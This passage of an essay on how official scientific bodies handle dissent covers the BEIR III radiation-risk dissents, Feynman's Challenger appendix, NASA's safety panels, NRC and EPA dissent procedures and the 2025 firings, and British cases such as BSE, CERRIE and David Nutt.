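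Rossi relied mainly on Nagasaki, where nearly all the radiation had been gamma rays. He plotted cancer deaths there against dose and saw no excess below about 300 rad, measured in the open air. Hiroshima had more cancer at the same dose, which Rossi attributed to the neutrons its bomb had also released. He therefore wanted a lower risk estimate for X-rays and gamma rays and a higher one for neutrons. A curve with both terms fitted the Nagasaki data best if small doses prevented cancer, but Rossi said the statistics were much too weak to support that claim.

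Radford replied that Nagasaki had too few heavily exposed survivors to support the argument. Only 684 people in the study had been over 20 at the time of the bombing and received more than 200 rad. The gap between the cities came mostly from a couple of unstable points at high doses, and below 100 rad a straight line fitted both cities reasonably well. He also objected that Rossi hadn't adjusted the graph for age, although cancer rates depend heavily on age and the survivors' ages differed between the two cities. Rossi had written that the adjustment would make only a minor difference but hadn't shown it.

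The Academy printed a third text, four pages of comments by Webster, who didn't regard them as a dissent. Two other members supported it, one of them Charles Mays, the earlier critic of Gofman and Tamplin. Webster accepted the linear-quadratic model but pointed out that the committee had altered its results after fitting the model. The fit to the bomb survivor data gave about 0.4 extra solid cancers per million people per year for each rad at low doses. Some members thought this was inconsistent with other evidence, and the committee changed an assumption about neutrons, which raised the figure to 1.4. Webster wrote that without this "arbitrary" step, the preferred estimates would be about a third as large. His comments made it easier to see that the committee's middle position also depended on judgement.

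### How the two dissenters fared

The Academy's next full review of the subject, BEIR V, came out in 1990. Its chairman, Arthur Upton, reported in a summary for physicists, *Health Effects of Low-Level Ionizing Radiation* (1991), that the committee had used a linear-quadratic curve for leukaemia and a straight line for all other cancers. The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006), known as BEIR VII, did the same. Radford's subcommittee had voted for the same division in 1977, and the Academy had withdrawn it in 1979.

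The sizes of the estimates also support Radford. The table gives the extra cancers expected over a lifetime if 100,000 people each receive 10 rad (0.1 sievert) at once.

| Estimate | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rossi, 1980 | about 9 | – |
| BEIR III, preferred model, 1980 | 80–220 | – |
| Radford, 1980 | – | 405–1,250, most likely about 750 |
| BEIR V, 1990 | 790 | – |
| BEIR VII, 2006 | – | about 1,000 |

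Two of these rows are calculated. BEIR III estimated that natural cancer deaths would rise by 0.5 to 1.4%, which is applied here to the 16% of people assumed to die of cancer anyway. Rossi's formula gives 1.7 deaths a year per million people at 10 rad, multiplied here by a generous 50 years. Radford's most likely figure is within the margin of error of the 2006 estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Rossi's is lower than the 1990 estimate by a factor of nearly 90.

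Upton gave three reasons why the estimates had risen so much since 1980. Scientists had revised the doses that the bomb survivors received. The survivors' extra deaths from cancer had increased as they grew older, especially among those exposed when young. And deaths from solid cancers turned out to rise more steeply with dose, along a straight line. Radford had argued for the last of these and warned about the second, calculating that only about a third of the eventual extra cancers had appeared by 1974. The new doses were more of a surprise. They badly weakened Rossi's argument because they greatly reduced the estimate of neutrons at Hiroshima, which he had blamed for the difference between the cities.

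Radford thought there were hints in cell experiments that a straight line might even underestimate the risk at low doses, but the 2006 committee found that the research as a whole didn't support this. That committee also applied a correction that lowers the straight-line estimates at low doses to roughly what the first part of a linear-quadratic curve would give. The 1980 majority was therefore partly right about the shape of the curve, though its risk estimates were too low. Later committees tested the dispute mainly at doses of 10 rad and above. The 1990 committee couldn't rule out that there was no risk at natural background levels.

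The independence of the successor committees is also open to question, because Upton had chaired BEIR III for its first months. But the National Research Council put Kellerer, who had co-written Rossi's theory, on the 2006 committee, which still chose the straight line for solid cancers.

Printing the dissents didn't change the official estimates in 1980, but it kept a better number in circulation. The rewritten report gave the cases of solid cancer and leukaemia in separate tables, and Radford added them together to get the total risk, so readers can now check his figure against later work. Without that later work, the EPA received two confident dissents that disagreed with the estimates in opposite directions, and had no indication of which was more likely to be right.

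### Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report

Radford could count on the Academy to print his statement, but the physicist Richard Feynman had to bargain for his. Feynman was a member of the presidential commission, chaired by the former Secretary of State William Rogers, that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. He agreed with the other commissioners that the cold had stiffened a rubber seal in a booster rocket and that this had caused the accident. But he wanted to say more about how NASA had judged the risk, so he wrote his own report on the shuttle's reliability.

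According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Rogers tried to get Feynman to tone down his text to protect NASA from budget cuts and public disappointment. Feynman refused. Accounts differ on whether he threatened to resign or to dissent from the whole report. Feynman later said he sent a telegram asking the commission to take his name off the report unless it printed his text unaltered and dropped a last-minute recommendation that the nation continue to support NASA. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, mediated and played down the matter as a dispute over a few words. The commission printed the text as Appendix F in the second volume. It kept the statement of support for NASA in the main report, but as a "concluding thought" instead of a recommendation.

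Feynman's threat to take his name off the report worked largely because he was famous. He had a Nobel Prize, and millions of people had seen him dip a piece of the seal material into iced water at a televised hearing. If his name had been missing, reporters would have asked why. An obscure engineer on the same commission could have sent the same telegram and got nothing. Because Feynman signed the main report, Appendix F is closer to a separate statement than a minority report.

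The appendix, Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, starts from a disagreement inside NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He compared that figure with the record of earlier rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 launches, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable even for a mature design, and that special care might reduce the risk to a little below 1 in 100.

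He also explained how the managers had become so confident. On earlier flights hot gas had eaten up to a third of the way through some of the seals, and NASA had taken this to mean a safety factor of three. But the designers had never intended the seals to erode. Any erosion meant something was happening that the engineers didn't understand, and one successful flight didn't guarantee that the next would be safe.

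By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two was about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'. This comparison is slightly unfair to the managers, because *Challenger* had already been lost when Feynman wrote. A fairer test uses only the 110 later flights, on which NASA lost one shuttle. The chance of at least one loss on those flights was 67% at the engineers' figure and about 0.1% at the managers', though this test is also imperfect because NASA had redesigned the boosters. NASA's own analysts later estimated that the early flights had carried a risk of around 1 in 10, so the engineers had probably been too optimistic as well.

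Events showed that Feynman was right about the managers' risk figure. His appendix made the figure public, so anyone could compare it with what happened, and NASA began doing more formal risk analysis after the accident. The appendix had less effect on the habit of mind he had described. Through the 1990s, pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the orbiter. The shuttle kept returning safely, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

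### The safety advisers and the loss of Columbia

NASA also had a standing group of outside critics, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Around 2000 the panel was warning that tight budgets were leading NASA to postpone safety improvements and neglect ageing ground equipment. In 2001 NASA removed five of the panel's nine members and two of its consultants. A sixth member, the retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, resigned over the removals. NASA said it wanted newer people with more current skills. Some of those removed believed the agency wanted less criticism.

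It is hard to tell who was right. Several members had served for a long time, and a term limit would remove friendly advisers as well as critical ones. But NASA chose when to apply the limit and who the replacements would be. The panel's warnings were already in print, so NASA did not suppress them, but every remaining member could see that another warning might lead to their removal.

In April 2002 the panel's outgoing chairman, Richard Blomberg, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. He said he was worried about a slow loss of safety margin that nobody would notice until it had gone too far, rather than about the next flight.

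On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of foam had hit its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. The investigation board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam, and listed years of tight resources and schedule pressure among the causes. These findings largely support the advisers' general warnings about money, staff and equipment, but they don't show that the advisers foresaw the accident, since the warnings did not single out the foam. There is also no good reason to think that the five members would have prevented it if they had stayed, because NASA had done little about their advice while they were there. The rest of the panel resigned together in September 2003, after Congress and the board had criticised it as ineffective.

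Brigadier General Duane Deal, a member of the board, dissented mildly. He worried that the board had listed some problems, such as weak quality inspections and corrosion, only as observations. NASA had a history of ignoring outside advice, and he thought it would find observations even easier to ignore than recommendations. The board printed his supplement in a later volume of its report.

### Seven members of the Return to Flight group

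The *Columbia* board had recommended 15 things for NASA to do before it flew again. NASA set up a Return to Flight Task Group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to check whether it had done them. In June 2005 the group announced that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15. The other three were the most directly connected with the accident: stopping the tank from shedding debris, toughening the orbiter against impacts, and making it possible to repair damage in orbit. NASA's leaders judged the remaining risk acceptable and launched *Discovery* on 26 July. A piece of foam weighing nearly a pound came off the tank but missed the orbiter.

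The group's final report followed in August. In an annex, seven of the group's roughly 25 members added observations much harsher than the main text. They included Dan Crippen, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, and Susan Helms, a former astronaut. The seven wrote that NASA's managers had let launch dates drive the work, had relaxed requirements that proved difficult to meet, and had often relied on opinion where they needed engineering analysis. In their view, the agency had not learned some of the main lessons of *Columbia* or *Challenger*.

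The foam that fell in July seems to support the seven, but it supports the whole group nearly as well, since all the members had agreed that NASA hadn't solved the debris problem. The seven had added an explanation, and a single piece of foam can't do much to confirm that. NASA then grounded the fleet for almost a year and removed the part of the tank's insulation that had failed. The remaining 21 flights all came home safely. This is weak evidence against the seven, because even if the risk of loss were 1 in 100 per flight, there would be about an 80% chance of 21 safe flights.

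Their observations came out three weeks after the launch, too late to affect the decision to fly, but they gave Congress and NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, a signed account of how the work had gone from people who had watched it for two years. The main report could hardly have provided one, because NASA had asked the group whether the agency had carried out particular recommendations, not for a general opinion of its managers.

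### What the Academies allow now

A member of an Academies committee today has a right to a printed dissent, even without Feynman's fame. In exchange, the Academies exercise more control over dissents than they did in 1980, and send them to the report's outside reviewers before printing them. In 1980, the National Research Council printed dissents without editing or review, under a notice that it took no responsibility for the content.

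Review would probably have improved both 1980 statements. A reviewer could have asked Rossi to adjust his graph for age before publication. Radford's dissent is roughly twice the present 5,000-word limit, and he could have cut much of it without weakening the argument.

The more troublesome condition is that a dissent must stay within the committee's assigned task. Radford's account of the vote, the deadline and the rewriting by post is the report's most detailed explanation of how the Academy came to replace its 1979 version. A strict reviewer might have told him that none of it concerned the effects of radiation. The seven members of the Return to Flight group might have met the same objection, because they had been asked about 15 recommendations and wrote about NASA's managers.

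## Formal procedures for government scientists who disagree, 1976–2026

Radford and Feynman were outsiders with other jobs to go back to. A scientist on an agency's staff is in a weaker position. The agency issues its conclusions in its own name, so the scientist usually has no signature to withhold, and the managers who reject an objection may also write the scientist's performance reviews. Several American agencies have procedures for staff scientists who disagree. One of the most detailed belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating nuclear power from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975.

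Robert Pollard managed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) safety review of the Indian Point reactors near New York City. He resigned when the agency was barely a year old and said on national television that the reactors weren't safe enough. Another engineer, Ronald Fluegge, resigned in October 1976 and accused the agency of hiding safety problems. By the end of the year the NRC had published two reports on 27 technical issues that its staff had raised. It also adopted an open-door policy, which lets employees take a concern to any manager, and added a formal procedure for written objections in 1980.

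### How an NRC employee objects

The NRC now has two procedures, and which one applies depends on whether the disputed document is final. An employee who helps write or review a draft can refuse to agree to it and give reasons, which the NRC calls non-concurrence. The NRC Office of the Inspector General dates the interim rules for non-concurrence to November 2006. A differing professional opinion (DPO) is an objection to a position the agency has already adopted. An employee whose non-concurrence is unsuccessful can raise the same objection as a DPO once the document is issued.

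The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2023) set out its rules for differing professional opinions (DPOs) in a directive approved that July. Any employee or contractor can file one, except the commissioners and some people in confidential or policy-making posts. Filers normally have to talk to their managers first. On the form, they describe the agency's position, their own view, and what might happen if the agency doesn't change its position. They can also suggest reviewers. The procedure doesn't cover anonymous objections, but a manager can file on behalf of someone who wants to stay unidentified.

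The case then goes through these steps:

| Step | Who acts | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Program manager and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal settlement | Filer and decision-maker | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | Program manager, with the filer and others | 10 |
| Review and report | Usually three NRC experts | 75 |
| Decision | Normally the head of the office that issued the disputed document | 30 |
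| Appeal | NRC's executive director or the Commission | 77 |

At screening, the NRC can reject an objection it has already considered, unless there is significant new information. If the filer suggests reviewers, the panel should normally include one of them. The chair cannot be the filer's supervisor or that person's supervisor, and "to the extent possible" the members should not have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the filer agree on a written summary of the issues, which limits what the panel can consider. The panel should ignore the filer's motives and qualifications.

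The panel only advises, and the head of the office that produced the disputed document can reject its conclusions as long as the filer gets the reasons in writing. Employees then have 15 business days to appeal, but contractors can't. The executive director decides the appeal, or the Commission does for offices that report directly to it. Neither has to appoint a new panel, and the decision is final. The filer must still do any work that follows from a decision they think is wrong. No one outside the agency rules on the case, which would last about eleven months if every stage took its full allowance.

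When the case closes, the filer can ask the NRC to release the file, but the manager who made the decision has the final say on what is released. Outsiders can also request the file under the Freedom of Information Act. A full file contains the objection, the panel's report and the decision, so a reader can compare the arguments much as they could with Radford's dissent. The NRC (2010) released one such file, including the appeal papers, about its plan to close the long-running safety issue of whether debris could clog a reactor's emergency cooling system.

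### How often staff use it, and the changes of 2026

Few people use the two procedures. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports a combined total of about ten cases a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. The figure doesn't show how many filers won, which would be more useful. A low number could mean that informal discussion settles most disputes, or that people are afraid to file.

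The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has repeatedly reviewed how it handles staff dissent. In December 1989 it appointed a special panel, which surveyed employees and interviewed people who had filed differing views. The NRC Office of the Inspector General issued its *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* in 2000, and the NRC appointed another panel in March 2001. In June 2018 the agency completed a study of reprisal and its "chilling effect" on staff with differing views, which the 2023 directive lists among the reasons for revising the rules. The directive bans reprisal, but the agency's need for such a study suggests that some staff had not felt free to object.

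In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reduced its goal for reviewing a differing professional opinion (DPO) from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days, and the new goal is 11 to 15. A screening tool now ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and the staff who review a case work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that reviews had been slow and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". Congress had asked for similar changes in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, as had the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors.

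Faster decisions can help filers too, since a ruling that arrives after a year may be too late to change anything. But the filer and the agency often disagree about how important a hazard is, and the tool has to rank the hazard before anyone has reviewed the argument. The new limit for a whole case is also less than a third of the time the old rules gave a panel to write its report. The NRC tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days, but two cases are too few to show whether quick reviews miss problems.

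### The dam above Oconee

A long dispute at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concerned a rare and hard-to-rank hazard, the failure of the Jocassee Dam, about 11 miles upstream of the three Oconee reactors in South Carolina. Duke Energy, which operates the dam and the reactors, had estimated in the early 1990s that a dam failure could flood the plant to a depth of up to about 17 feet, but the wall protecting a building with essential backup equipment was only five feet high. NRC analysts later put the chance of the dam failing at about 1 in 3,600 a year. In April 2009 Melanie Galloway, a manager in the NRC's risk division, filed a non-concurrence against a draft letter to Duke because she thought the agency wasn't acting firmly enough. The NRC sent the letter, though in 2010 it got Duke to commit to interim precautions.

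In 2011, after a tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, NRC engineer Richard Perkins led a report on dams upstream of American reactors. The NRC released it in March 2012 with many passages blacked out on security grounds. That September, Perkins wrote to the agency's Inspector General that officials had misused the security label to keep embarrassing information from the public. A few days later, his colleague Lawrence Criscione sent a letter about the Oconee nuclear plant to the NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, with copies to members of Congress. The Inspector General's office investigated Criscione over the release of the information, but federal prosecutors declined to bring a case.

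Neither letter was a DPO, and the procedure would have been a poor fit. Under the present rules, accusations of misconduct go to the Inspector General instead, and managers decide what the public sees, the practice Perkins was complaining about.

The NRC's redactions look at least partly like suppression. The agency had some reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a dam failure would disable a nuclear plant could interest an attacker. But anybody with a map could see that the reactors were below a large dam, and an agency that took the risk of an attack seriously would presumably have wanted better flood protection sooner.

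It is less clear whether the two men were right about the danger. Duke added flood protection, but its later modelling, which the NRC accepted, predicted a smaller flood. The dam is still standing. This is weak evidence that they were wrong, because with a 1 in 3,600 chance of failing each year, the dam had a 99.6% chance of surviving the 14 years since their letters.

### Seven engineers petition their own agency

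In January 2012 the Byron plant in Illinois lost one of the three phases, or conductors, that carried outside power to a reactor. The protective equipment didn't detect the fault, so the emergency generators didn't start, and several motors important to safety tripped. The operators needed about eight minutes to work out what was wrong and disconnect the faulty supply by hand.

The NRC soon recognised that nearly every American plant had the same weakness. It asked the owners for information but left the repairs to a voluntary industry programme. In February 2016 seven NRC electrical engineers, signing as private citizens, petitioned the agency to order prompt repairs or shut the plants down. They used a rule that lets any member of the public request enforcement.

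A differing professional opinion may have appealed less to the engineers because it ends in a memo that managers can keep inside the agency, while a petition is public from the start and asks for a specific order. The NRC ordered no shutdowns, but the owners installed detection equipment. The agency later let plants rely on an alarm and a human operator, without automatic disconnection, if their risk calculations supported it. The engineers were right about the defect, which the NRC had never denied, but its urgency remains a matter of judgement that no later accident has settled.

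### The FDA, the EPA and the order of May 2025

Each centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own procedure for scientific disputes, and an employee who loses can appeal to a board under the agency's chief scientist. Ellis Unger, a senior drug reviewer, appealed in 2016 after Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen for a fatal muscle disease. The main trial had only 12 patients. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, agreed with Unger that the evidence was inadequate, but the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock. The agency published the arguments on both sides when it approved the drug.

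The EPA has relied more on general principles. Its 2012 scientific integrity policy protects staff who express differing scientific opinions, and an official hears complaints, but the policy doesn't provide a panel and a timetable like the NRC's. In September 2024 the EPA's Inspector General found that managers had retaliated against three scientists who disagreed with them about the risks of new chemicals.

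On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It required agencies to return to the integrity policies they had on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term, until they wrote new ones. The EPA had to return to its 2012 policy and drop a January 2025 update. The new policies must follow nine principles, including reproducibility and openness about uncertainty.

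The order directs agencies to encourage opposing views and to protect employees from attempts to deter alternative scientific opinions. But it also makes a political appointee at each agency responsible for judging alleged violations and sending cases for discipline. Complaints that career officials had usually handled, including those accusing an agency's political leaders of distorting the evidence, now go to one of those leaders.

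### The staff declarations of 2025

Within weeks of the order, large groups of federal scientists objected in public without using any of these procedures. On 9 June more than 300 employees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), many of them anonymous, sent the Bethesda Declaration to their director, Jay Bhattacharya, to protest against cancelled research grants and political interference. They modelled it on the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 attack on lockdowns that Bhattacharya co-wrote. He replied that they had misunderstood his policies but that respectful dissent was productive, and he later met some of them. In November the NIH put one of the organisers, Jenna Norton, on leave, which she regards as retaliation. Staff at NASA and the National Science Foundation also signed public letters, Scientific American reported.

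The EPA reacted much more harshly. About 270 current and former employees signed a "Declaration of Dissent" on 30 June 2025, according to Senator Van Hollen's office (2026). They accused the agency of ignoring its own scientific assessments and promoting a culture of fear. They wrote that they were acting in their personal capacity and on their own time. On 3 July the EPA put about 140 of them on leave and announced a "zero-tolerance policy" towards staff who were "unlawfully undermining" the administration's agenda.

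The EPA's own lawyers had advised against action against the employees who signed the declaration. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Betanzo v. EPA Complaint* (2026) quotes internal emails released under the Freedom of Information Act. The complaint gives one side of a lawsuit, but the emails are hard to dismiss. Justina Fugh, the senior ethics lawyer, found no ethics violation. Nathanael Nichols, an employment lawyer, wrote on 2 July that the agency should take no action. He explained that the First Amendment protects government employees who speak as private citizens on a matter of public concern, as long as their speech doesn't interfere with their work, and that the declaration seemed to meet this test.

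Kaeding (2026) reported in *Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings* that Nichols repeated the advice on 28 August. The next day the EPA fired two biologists at its laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota. Both were still on probation and had excellent reviews. The EPA said the declaration contained misleading information but never specified what was wrong.

The senators' letter gives 20 firings, while Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) gives around 15. Both figures include seven probationary employees. The EPA reportedly said it chose them because they had "public-facing" jobs. Most of the other signers with stronger job protection received a reprimand or a two-week suspension. As with the removals from NASA's safety panel, the criticism was already public, but the punishments could deter other scientists from dissenting.

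Six of those fired appealed in December 2025 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. They argued that the EPA had violated their right to free speech and punished them for their perceived politics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB* (2025). The appeals were still open in April 2026, according to a lawyer for the group cited in PEER's *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite legal risk warning*.

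The seven on probation had no ordinary right of appeal to the board, and their lawyers argue that the EPA singled them out for that reason. The two Duluth biologists complained to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers, and were still waiting in July 2026. Even after such a complaint, the board would decide only whether the agency had retaliated for whistleblowing and would not review the merits of the firing, according to an EPA termination notice (2025). All seven sued on 30 June 2026 in federal courts in Washington and Illinois, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Seven Former EPA Workers File Lawsuits Alleging Unjust Firings*.

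Two other lawsuits go beyond individual firings. Elin Warn Betanzo, a water engineer who lost her seat on an EPA advisory council in January 2026 after signing, is asking a court in Michigan to strike down the zero-tolerance policy. Wagner (2026), in *EPA union sues management over contract termination*, reported at the end of September that the employees' union had also sued, alleging that the EPA cancelled the union's contract partly to make the signers easier to discipline.

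## British advisory committees and their dissenters, 1988–2021

The EPA scientists who signed the 2025 declaration worked for the agency they criticised, whereas British ministers get much of their scientific advice from part-time committees of outside experts. These experts keep their university or company jobs, but a minister can usually appoint and remove them. The government wrote its rules for these committees largely in response to two scandals, one over mad cow disease and the other over the sacking of a drugs adviser. Between the two scandals, a committee on radiation split so badly that two of its members helped to write a rival report.

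### Mad cow disease

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in late 1986. In 1988 ministers asked the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to lead a working party of four on how it might affect animal and human health. None of the four specialised in spongiform encephalopathies.

The working party reported in February 1989. It thought that cattle had probably caught BSE from feed containing the remains of sheep with scrapie, a similar disease. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for some two centuries without apparent harm, so the working party reasoned that BSE would probably be harmless to them too. It called the risk to humans "remote", but added that if this was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

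The argument was obviously weak because, if the disease had already passed from sheep to cattle, it could cross between species, and nobody knew whether it had changed on the way. The government had accepted the working party's early advice to destroy visibly ill cattle, but BSE takes about five years to produce symptoms, so people went on eating infected animals that looked healthy. The working party's report advised against using certain cattle organs in baby food but did not extend the advice to food for adults.

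Southwood later said that the group had considered a wider ban on the riskiest organs but thought the agriculture ministry would never accept it. If that is right, the report understated how cautious the group wanted to be, and readers could not have known this. The group also misjudged the ministry, which announced such a ban a few months later.

Officials and ministers mostly quoted the reassuring half of the published advice and not its caveat. In May 1990 vets reported that a domestic cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE might spread through food. The government's chief medical officer said that everyone could eat beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, called for the slaughter of infected herds and warned that the country might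 lose a generation. A parliamentary committee treated him as a crank.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is always fatal, and had probably caught it from BSE. The BSE Inquiry, chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, counted more than 80 cases by September 2000. The British total eventually reached 178.

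Lacey was therefore right that BSE could infect people, but he greatly overestimated how many it would infect. The working party had poor grounds for calling the risk to people "remote", and the human cases are also strong evidence against that judgement.

Phillips published his report in October 2000, after nearly three years of work. He concluded that the government had not lied, because officials believed what they said about the risk. But he called it a mistake that they had run a campaign of reassurance because they feared the public would overreact. They had treated the Southwood report as conclusive, although it gave only a provisional opinion based on thin evidence. Phillips also criticised the working party for not explaining its reasoning well enough for anyone to check it. He found that officials had restricted information about BSE in the first half of 1987, which made it harder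 for vets to learn how far the disease had spread.

The 1987 restriction fits the definition of suppression used here, since the officials' concerns included trade and publicity, but the loss of the caveat doesn't, because anyone could buy and read the report. To remedy both, Phillips wanted committees to publish their advice with the reasons and the uncertainties, and departments to examine that advice critically instead of adopting it whole.

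### Two members against a radiation committee

In 2001 the environment minister Michael Meacher helped set up the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE), which seemed to follow this advice. Its 12 members were chosen because they disagreed. Some came from the government's radiation protection board, one from the nuclear industry, and others from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. The chairman was Dudley Goodhead, the physicist whose calculations Radford had cited in his BEIR III dissent. The committee was supposed to explain any disagreements it couldn't resolve.

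An internal emitter is a radioactive substance that someone has swallowed or inhaled. Regulators estimate its harm by averaging the energy it deposits in an organ over the whole organ, then applying risk figures that come mainly from atomic-bomb survivors, whose exposure was mostly external. Chris Busby, a chemist who ran a small research group called Green Audit, and Richard Bramhall of the Low Level Radiation Campaign thought this method was badly wrong, because a speck of plutonium irradiates the few cells next to it and hardly touches the rest. Busby compared the averaging to treating a hot coal in the mouth the same as sitting by a fire.

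The other ten members accepted part of the argument, agreeing that the dose from some internal emitters was uncertain by a factor of ten or more and that the true risk could be higher or lower than the official figure. Busby and Bramhall believed the official figure was hundreds of times too low for some substances.

Busby proposed what he called the second event theory to explain so large an error. Most cells in the body are not dividing. He argued that if radiation damages one of these cells, it may start to repair itself and divide, that it is unusually sensitive for about ten hours, and that a second hit in that time could cause a lasting mutation. External radiation rarely hits the same cell twice in so short a time. But strontium-90, a common component of fallout, decays into yttrium-90, which is also radioactive and has a half-life of 64 hours, so the same atom can emit radiation twice.

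The timing is possible, since about one yttrium atom in ten decays within ten hours of forming (1 − 2^(−10/64) ≈ 0.10). However, the second particle must also hit the same cell, which is likely only if the atom is in or right beside that cell's nucleus, and the body handles strontium much like calcium, putting most of it into bone mineral. Critics also doubted that damaged cells behave as the theory requires. Busby also relied heavily on statistics, especially reports of extra leukaemia among children along the Welsh coast of the Irish Sea and among infants born after the Chernobyl accident.

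The committee first met in December 2001 and held 16 meetings (Hansard, 2004). By the summer of 2004 relations had broken down. Individual members had criticised the committee's work in emails before that work was finished, and the MP Llew Smith asked whether they had broken the conditions of their membership. The minister, Elliot Morley, replied that he knew of the emails, though nobody had sent them directly to his department (Hansard, 2004).

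Busby and Bramhall had written a dissenting statement for the final report, but the committee left it out after government lawyers advised that members could be legally liable for inaccurate statements in a report they had all issued. The two men then published their own account with Paul Dorfman, who had worked in the committee's secretariat. *CERRIE Minority Report 2004* (Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman, 2004) came out in August, two months before the official report. Meacher, who had left the government by then, wrote in the foreword that he was "deeply disappointed" that they had needed to publish it. According to Hansard, ministers received the official report on 20 October, together with advice on it from the standing committee on radiation and health, which broadly supported the majority.

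Leaving the statement out is hard to defend. The committee existed to set out disagreements, and it could have printed the statement with a disclaimer, as the National Research Council did with the BEIR III dissents. But the majority thought the statement contained errors, so the legal objection was partly a scientific one. The official report also discussed the second event theory at some length, though the discussion came from people who rejected it, and nobody stopped the minority report. If this was suppression at all, it was fairly weak.

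### What later evidence says about the claim

The best test of the claim about strontium comes from the Techa River in Russia. Between 1949 and 1956 a Soviet plutonium plant dumped radioactive waste into the river, and villagers drank the water. Russian and American researchers have followed almost 30,000 of them for decades. Their bone marrow, where leukaemia starts, received about 40 rad on average, mostly from strontium-90. The researchers found that a dose of this size roughly doubled the leukaemia rate, which is in the range expected from studies of the atomic bomb survivors. If the official figure for strontium had been 100 times too low, the rate would have risen about a hundredfold.

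Busby has argued that risk need not rise steadily with dose, because larger doses kill damaged cells before they become cancerous. This argument could reconcile his theory with the Techa results, but it also makes the theory difficult to test, since a low cancer rate at any one dose no longer counts against it.

Studies of workers who inhaled plutonium have likewise found more lung cancer, at rates broadly consistent with the official estimates. However, when staff of the Welsh cancer registry checked the figures in 2008, they did not find the excess of childhood leukaemia that Busby had reported.

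The strongest evidence on the dissenters' side came from Germany at about the same time. Researchers there found that children under five who lived within 5 kilometres of a nuclear power station had about twice the usual rate of leukaemia. The estimated doses were at least 1,000 times too small to explain this. Either something else caused the extra cases, such as an infection that spreads when newcomers move into rural areas, or the dose estimates or the risk model were badly wrong. A British study in 2011 found no significant excess near Britain's nuclear power stations. The German result remains unexplained, but the doses and cancers of the Techa villagers are much better evidence about internal emitters than the distance between a child's home and a reactor.

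The committee treated Busby and Bramhall poorly, but their main claim was almost certainly wrong. They were right that radiation doses averaged over an organ can mislead, but most of their colleagues already agreed. Excluding their dissenting statement probably helped them in public, because a campaigner can use a banned statement more effectively than an appendix printed beside the majority's reply.

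### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt's science was much closer to the mainstream. Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. British law puts illegal drugs into three classes, with the heaviest penalties for class A. Ministers must consult the council before changing the list, but they don't have to take its advice. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C, but the government moved it up to class B. Early in 2009 the council advised moving ecstasy down from class A, and the government refused.

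In 2007 Nutt and three colleagues asked experts to score 20 substances for physical harm, dependence and damage to society. Alcohol ranked fifth most harmful and tobacco ninth, ahead of cannabis (11th), LSD (14th) and ecstasy (18th). In January 2009 he wrote an article about "equasy", a name he invented for an addiction to horse riding. He calculated that riding causes serious harm about once in every 350 outings, compared with about once in every 10,000 uses of ecstasy. He wanted to show that people judge drug risks differently from other risks. Jacqui Smith, then home secretary, told him to apologise, and he did.

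That July Nutt gave a lecture at King's College London in which he repeated that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs, attacked the decision on cannabis and accused Smith of distorting the research. The college published the text in late October. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, asked Nutt to resign the next day.

Johnson's reasons concerned Nutt's role, not his data. He said that Nutt had confused the public by crossing the line from giving advice to campaigning against government policy, and that he had lost confidence in him. Nutt replied that he had spoken as an academic, about his own research, at a university.

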